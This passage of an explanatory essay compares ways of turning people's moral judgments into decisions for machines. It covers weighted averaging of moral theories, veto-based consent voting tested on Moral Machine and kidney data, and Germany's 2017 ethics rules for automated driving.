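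But the robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil cut the weight of every verdict that relies on a difficult calculation to a tenth. Only the second theory's verdict on the patient keeps its full weight, because it relies on a simple rule about saving lives. After rescaling so that each room's weights add up to 1, the weights for the patient's room are 0.13 and 0.87, and the patient's score rises to 2.61. The insulin's score stays at 2.2, so the robot saves the patient even though both theories rank the insulin above the patient.

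This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Szabo and Modgil compare the violation to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. They conclude that the violation is acceptable and shows the limits of methods that don't account for context.

The example may instead count against their way of adjusting the weights. Both verdicts on the insulin are unreliable, but rescaling gives them back their original weights of 0.6 and 0.4, as if both were reliable. Their worry is still reasonable. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five in a survey where success is certain might refuse if the rescue could fail, and an average of survey answers can't reflect that.

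### Consent instead of averages

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask voters to rank the options and to say which ones they find acceptable. Their methods return every option that society can be said to consent to, which may be all of them or none.

The simplest method accepts any option that enough voters approve. A second gives minorities a limited veto. For example, a fifth of the voters can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer more than four fifths of the options to it. A third method also allows a veto, but measures the objectors against the option's supporters instead of all voters. Twenty objectors facing eighty supporters then have the same veto power as a quarter of the electorate would under the second method, and no option can pass without the approval of at least half of the voters.

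Suppose there are ten policies. Nine allow killing one person to save more than a threshold number of others, and the thresholds range from 2 to a million. The tenth never allows it. The absolutist 20% approve only of the tenth and like the others less the more killing they permit. Under the second method they can block the most permissive policy. Under the third they can block the two most permissive, even if everyone else approves of both. The veto works less well for people who don't object to some policies more than others. If the 20% regard all nine as equally wrong, they can't block any, because they prefer only one of the ten policies to each of them.

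Dong and colleagues tested their methods on Moral Machine data, but the 137 "voters" were countries, each with a single set of fitted weights. The researchers generated the policies at random and simulated the approvals, for instance by assuming that each country approved of the 20% of policies it ranked highest. In all 60 simulated elections, the second method accepted at least one policy that fewer than half the countries approved of.

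None of the methods, not even simple majority approval, accepted a policy that a minority could have vetoed under the second method's rule. This doesn't show that majority approval is safe for absolutists, because a country's weights already combine its absolutists with everyone else, and the approvals were simulated, so no actual person refused anything. When the voters were 301 individuals with weights for kidney allocation, majority approval did accept policies in 37 of 60 elections that a minority could have vetoed, although those approvals were also simulated.

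### A policy written as rules

Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and a bishop. They wrote rules instead of averaging people's preferences.

One rule requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this can prevent injury to a person. This gives people strict priority over animals, so no number of dogs could outweigh a man. In Agrawal and colleagues' fitted model, five dogs can outweigh a man, given the model's character values and human bonus. Another rule strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age or gender. Even a small weight on these features would treat them as reasons, which the rule excludes. The same rule forbids people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved.

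The rules give less guidance about numbers. The commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." These statements seem to conflict, but TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview about the rules, distinguishes them by whether the victims can be identified. Nobody may decide to bring about a particular person's death, but a programmer who reduces casualties in general doesn't know who will be hurt. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, German law now prohibits cars from ranking lives by personal characteristics but does not explicitly prohibit counting lives.

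Rules like these avoid turning a ban into a number, but they leave gaps. A car that may not choose by gender still needs some other way to choose. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving thinks nobody can fully standardise decisions between one life and another, or program them so that they are beyond ethical question. Somebody also has to decide which constraints to include. The ban on using gender matches what most people say they want when equal treatment is an option, but surveys have produced conflicting results about age.

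### The case for averaging

When a car must hit someone, it has to act even if its designers haven't settled on a principle. Averaging people's choices always produces a decision, and it can be combined with rules. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest adding ethical and legal principles over time and using the average only where those principles don't settle the case. Similarly, Freedman and colleagues' kidney algorithm uses people's judgments only to break ties. Putting rules first protects constraints that society has agreed to adopt, but it doesn't help a minority whose constraint the rules leave out.

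Averaging can also take account of how strongly people feel. Suppose that 60% of people give taking one life the same weight as saving 2, and 40% give it the same weight as saving 12. The majority would kill one person to save five, but the average weight is 6, so the averaged policy forbids it. This is arguably right, because the killing is better by 3 on the majority's scale and worse by 7 on the minority's.

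That argument requires the two scales to be comparable, but fitted weights may not be. Noothigattu and colleagues' model assumes the same amount of noise for every voter, so it gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently. A person who always follows a simple rule could therefore have far more influence than someone who cares just as much but finds the cases difficult.

The best argument against giving every constraint a veto is that the vetoes might rule out every option. If one person forbids steering a car into anybody and another forbids letting the larger group die, they may rule out both options in the same dilemma. Dong and colleagues' data suggest that this problem is common. In one of their datasets, real people ranked four AI-written answers to ethical questions and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 144 of the 319 cases, every answer was unacceptable to at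 least one person, so giving everyone a veto would have left no answer to choose.

A limited veto avoids this. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that a group can safely be allowed to block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. Any greater power could result in every option being blocked. The absolutists would not get the policy they want, but their influence would depend on how many of them there are and how they rank the alternatives, and nobody would have to choose a number for "never".
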